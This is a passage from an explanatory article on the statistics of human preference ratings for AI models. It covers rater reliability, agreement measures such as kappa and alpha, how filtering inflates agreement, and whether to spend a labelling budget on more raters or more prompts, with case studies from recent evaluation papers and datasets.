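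When a developer averages raters' scores, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

reliability of *k* raters = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of a single rater, meaning the share of the variation in that rater's scores that reflects real differences between items. If *r* is 0.3, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.56, and the average of seven raters' scores has a reliability of 0.75.

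The formula treats any preference the raters share as a real difference between items. Seven students who all love long answers would get a high reliability, and their labels would correctly predict what seven similar students would prefer, but they wouldn't show what tenants prefer.

Shared mistakes also limit what a larger panel can achieve. If the correlation between raters' errors is *c*, then *k* raters carry as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, seven raters count as 3.2 independent raters, a hundred count as 4.8, and a panel of any size counts as fewer than five.

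### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand but can be high by chance. If two raters each pick the longer response 90% of the time without reading either one, they will agree on 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing raw agreement with the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each label:

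kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the two raters above agreed on 85% of pairs, their kappa would be only 0.17. If each had instead picked the longer response half the time, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa that squares the size of each disagreement, so a gap of four steps counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

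Cohen's kappa compares two raters at a time. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, including when each rater labels only some of the items. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

Alpha can be low even when most people prefer the same response. If 65% of people prefer one response in every pair, and the favored response is equally often on the left and the right, two raters will agree 54.5% of the time, for an alpha of about 0.09. That agreement rate is close to chance, but with enough raters the majority would be clear on every pair. A single-rater reliability of 0.3 corresponds to a larger majority, about 77%.

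### Many labels from a few people

If one rater likes short answers, that taste will influence all 1,000 of the rater's labels, so they are not 1,000 independent opinions.

Suppose people choose a new model's response over the old one's 60% of the time on average. Individuals vary around that average with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and so do prompts. The uncertainty in the measured rate then has three parts:

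variance = (rater variance / number of raters) + (prompt variance / number of prompts) + (remaining variance / number of labels)

More prompts shrink the second and third parts but leave the first unchanged. The margins of error would be roughly as follows:

| Raters | Prompts | Labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20 | 140 | ±15 points |
| 7 | 200 | 1,400 | ±12 points |
| 7 | 2,000 | 14,000 | ±11 points |
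| 70 | 200 | 1,400 | ±5 points |
| 140 | 140 | 140 | ±8 points |

Collecting a hundred times as many labels from the same seven people reduces the margin by only four points. The margin in the last row is even smaller, with 140 labels in total, because each label comes from a different person. These margins assume that the raters are a random sample of the people the developer cares about. Recruiting only students would add an error that none of the three parts measures.

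### Seven readers and two papers

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026) examines whether models trained to reason at length write short stories with more psychological depth. Seven students each compared 60 pairs of stories by AI models. In 40 pairs, one story was by GPT-5 and the other by the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 used its default reasoning effort in half of these pairs and high effort in the other half. The remaining 20 pairs compared two DeepSeek models. For each pair, the students answered five questions on qualities such as empathy and one on overall preference.

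Readers' raw agreement averaged 53.9%, with an alpha of 0.070. The reliability of a single reader's judgment was 0.08, and that of the average of all seven was 0.33. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.75 would take about 35 readers.

At its default effort, GPT-5 won 84 of 140 votes on overall preference, or 60%. If those votes were independent, the interval would be about 52% to 68%, a clear win. The researchers instead used a statistical model that allows for differences between pairs and between readers, which widened the interval to 43% to 78%. Individual readers chose the reasoning model's story between 37% and 80% of the time.

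The researchers also redrew their sample thousands of times to simulate repeating the study. Of the 18 results, one for each question in each of the three matchups, 10 differed significantly from an even split when they redrew only the story pairs. Only five did when they redrew only the readers, a difference that more stories would not have removed.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models? Depends on Who's Judging* (September 2026) almost certainly reports on the same panel, so its results should not be counted as independent confirmation. It also describes seven readers from English and psychology departments, chosen from 70 applicants and paid $100 each. The 60 pairs, 2,520 judgments, 112 written comments, vote totals and alpha of 0.070 all match.

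The September paper reports 11 of the 18 voting results as significant, compared with five in the November paper. It gives GPT-5's 60% an interval of 53% to 70%. Both papers describe a model that accounts for variation among pairs and readers, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The November paper's wider intervals are more believable because the September paper also reports that five results remained significant when the readers were resampled.

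The two papers also differ on why agreement was low. The September paper leaves open whether the cause was taste, noise or questions that couldn't separate such similar stories. The November paper argues for real differences in taste. Its best evidence is that each reader's overall preference tended to follow particular qualities, which random clicking would not produce. But the same pattern could appear if readers formed a quick overall impression and carried it into every answer. No reader judged the same pair twice, so the data can't show whether their preferences were stable.

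The November paper also reports that all seven readers agreed on overall preference for three of the 60 pairs. It attributes this to clear differences in quality, but chance is also a plausible explanation. If 60% of readers in general favored one story in every pair, which fits the raw agreement on that question, a panel of seven would be unanimous on about two of the 60 pairs.

The AI judges in the same study are an example of how similar raters can agree with one another and still disagree with people. All five versions of the judge favored the reasoning models, in 78% to 96% of comparisons, while the human readers favored them 58% of the time on the same questions. Three of the five versions used the same underlying model.

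### Three colleagues and 150 pairs

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three internally recruited volunteers compare a model's responses to 150 prompts before and after training. They describe the check as "not intended as a statistically powered human evaluation".

| Rater | Preferred the trained model | Tie | Preferred the original |
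|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 58 | 15 |
| 2 | 82 | 51 | 17 |
| 3 | 68 | 70 | 12 |

Each rater preferred the trained model about five times as often as the original. With 150 pairs, that is good evidence about these three people's preferences, but weak evidence about anyone else's. If half of all possible raters leaned toward the original model, three chosen at random would all lean toward the trained model one time in eight. People the research team recruited internally are also likely to have more in common than three members of the public.

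Weng and colleagues give no agreement statistic, and the totals don't show whether the three raters favored the trained model on the same pairs. This matters little for the claim that the trained model won more often, but it would be very important if someone used the majority labels as training data.

### How filtering raises reported agreement

A high agreement figure can come from how a team selected its labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a weighted kappa of 0.890, far higher than any agreement figure in the story study, but the researchers calculated it after keeping only the three labels per pair that agreed most closely.

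If five people chose between A and B by flipping coins, at least three of their choices would match, so keeping the three closest labels would always give perfect agreement.

HelpSteer3's raters chose from six options, ranging from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, so random labels would not match perfectly, but the ones kept would still agree closely. If five people picked at random and the researchers kept the three closest labels, the weighted kappa would be about 0.8, by a rough calculation.

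The researchers also removed pairs whose three remaining labels differed by more than two points. This rule can affect only pairs with three or four valid labels. With five, at least three raters must favor the same response, and labels that favor the same response can't differ by more than two points.

Reward models trained on the dataset scored well on separate tests, so the labels contain useful information and weren't just random choices. The researchers list filtering among the reasons for the high kappa, along with strict recruitment and quality control. But we can't tell from that figure how much the original raters agreed.

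An earlier dataset in the series, *HelpSteer2* (2024), gives some idea of the effect. The raters' helpfulness scores had a weighted kappa of 0.465 at first. This rose to 0.706 in the published data after several quality-control steps, including keeping the three closest labels.

### Whether disagreement is error or information

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diverging Preferences* that a label that differs from the rest is usually not a mistake, which weakens the case for filtering. They examined the individual labels behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels. MultiPref has four raters for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000.

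A pair is "diverging" if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a strong preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters had strong preferences in opposite directions in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa on all the labels, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

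To find out why, three of the researchers read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

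Even the errors are mistakes in the responses, not by the raters, though raters may have disagreed because some of them missed the mistakes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences. In the deposit task, a split between A and B would probably count as a disagreement about detail and format.

The researchers' evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because they inferred the causes of disagreement from the text without asking the raters. Most pairs of responses differ in length, so a split caused by a careless rater clicking the wrong button could easily be attributed to "amount of detail". The share of diverging pairs doesn't rule out rater error either. If every pair had a right answer and each of four raters independently missed it 10% of the time, 34% of pairs would have at least one dissenting label.

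Disagreement between raters is partly predictable, which it wouldn't be if it came only from random mistakes. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that estimate both how good people will find a response and how much they will differ. Given one pair of responses on which raters had strongly opposed preferences and one on which they mostly agreed, the best of these models identified the divisive pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2. Guessing would give 50%, and ordinary Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than that. Some of the disagreement these models predict could still be error, because raters make more mistakes on difficult pairs.

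Other disagreement comes from instructions that leave unclear what counts as an error. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), three experts judged each response to a prompt containing text and an image. In pilot rounds, some experts marked responses down over details that the image left unclear, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the researchers told the experts to concentrate on major errors and omissions, the share of correctness judgments on which all three agreed rose from 61% to 75%.

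A developer can collect follow-up data to learn why some raters dissent. If they repeat their choice a week later, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. If they change it after reading a clearer question, the instructions were probably unclear. If they keep it after someone points out a factual error, they may value something else more than accuracy.

Keeping each rater's labels is safer, even when the developer trains on the majority label. Collecting more labels can reduce the noise from errors, but it will not recover a minority's preference if the new labels are filtered the same way.

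### More items or more raters

A developer who can afford 1,000 labels could collect one on each of 1,000 prompts or five on each of 200. One label per prompt gives a better estimate of how often people prefer a new model, as long as a different person supplies each label. Under the variation assumed earlier, the margin of error would be about 3.0 percentage points with 1,000 prompts and 3.6 with 200. A second label on the same prompt adds some information, but a label on a new prompt also reduces the risk that the chosen prompts are unusual.

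*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) used real evaluations to check how often repeated studies would rank systems in the same order. Studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that also favors more items when budgets are large, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons.

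A developer who wants to know how people's judgments vary on each item needs many raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two models against human judgments. Adding items helped most when the researchers counted each model's wins, but adding ratings per item helped most when they measured how far each model's scores were from the human ones. With the second measure, a test with 1,000 items still needed at least 25 raters per item to show a significant difference, a total of 25,000 labels, which few test sets have.

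Many such calculations also ignore that the same people rate many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this and found that studies need larger budgets and more raters. For one dataset, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100. For another, it rose from 9 to 20 when separate groups of raters handled separate batches of items. This split is convenient, but it makes differences between the groups hard to separate from differences between the items.

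These findings suggest a mixed design for most preference projects, with one label on most prompts, from as many people as possible, and many labels on each prompt in a random subset. The single labels estimate the average, and the repeated labels show how much people disagree. A handful of labels per prompt is too few to measure disagreement. Even with ten raters per prompt, the minimum for part of the Community Alignment dataset, a 6–4 split is compatible with anything from 31% to 83% support.

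### When a few experts are better than a crowd

A small panel of experts can be the better choice when a question has a right answer that most people don't know. Suppose tenancy lawyers correctly identify D's seven-day rule as false 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority of three lawyers will be right 97% of the time. Raters who are right 55% of the time would need a panel of about 360 to match that.

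Suppose instead that the rule sounds convincing and only 40% of ordinary raters recognize it as false. The majority vote of seven raters would then be right 29% of the time, and that of 101 raters only 2% of the time, so a larger crowd would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

Yasunaga and colleagues paid specialists in mathematics and 30 college subjects $250 an hour. When the specialists checked responses that had reached the correct final answer, they found flawed reasoning in about 40% of them. Comparing only the final answers with an answer key would have missed all of these flaws. Three experts per item was a reasonable choice for this task, which depended more on knowledge than on the number of votes.

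Expertise doesn't help in the same way with questions of taste. Three lawyers may be worse than three random tenants at judging whether tenants prefer a short reply or a template letter, since lawyers are used to long documents. Experts trained in the same tradition can also share a mistake, so the 97% figure is optimistic.

A small panel is also enough when raters only extend the designers' own judgment, because the designers aren't a sample of anyone else.

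### What a small study should report

Readers can judge a small study fairly if they know who made the choices and what happened to the labels afterward. The report should include:

- **The counts.** Give the number of raters, items, labels per item and labels per rater, including the share from the busiest raters. "1,400 judgments" could come from seven people or from 1,400.
- **The people.** Explain who recruited the raters, from where, for what pay, and what they knew about the subject.
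- **The question.** Print the exact instructions and options, including whether raters could choose a tie. The seven story readers could not, so some of their votes may record indifference.
- **Every label.** Release individual labels with anonymous rater codes, so others can recalculate the results.
- **Agreement before and after filtering.** Give raw agreement and a chance-corrected figure for each, and the number of labels, items and raters removed. Removing inconsistent raters can change majority verdicts, so the rule matters as much as the count.
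- **An interval that allows for both raters and items.** With very few raters, show each person's result as well.
- **The smallest difference the study could detect.** In the story study it was about 13 percentage points for one matchup, even before allowing for differences between readers. The researchers could therefore draw no conclusion from the 2.9-point gap between GPT-5's two effort settings.

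Some teams also recalculate their results leaving out each rater in turn. In the story study, this changed the overall result by at most 4.1 points. The check shows whether a result depends on one unusual rater, but not what seven other people would have chosen.

The wording of the main finding should match the panel. "Three of five crowd workers picked A as the best answer" is accurate, but claiming that "users prefer A" would require many more raters, chosen to resemble the model's users.
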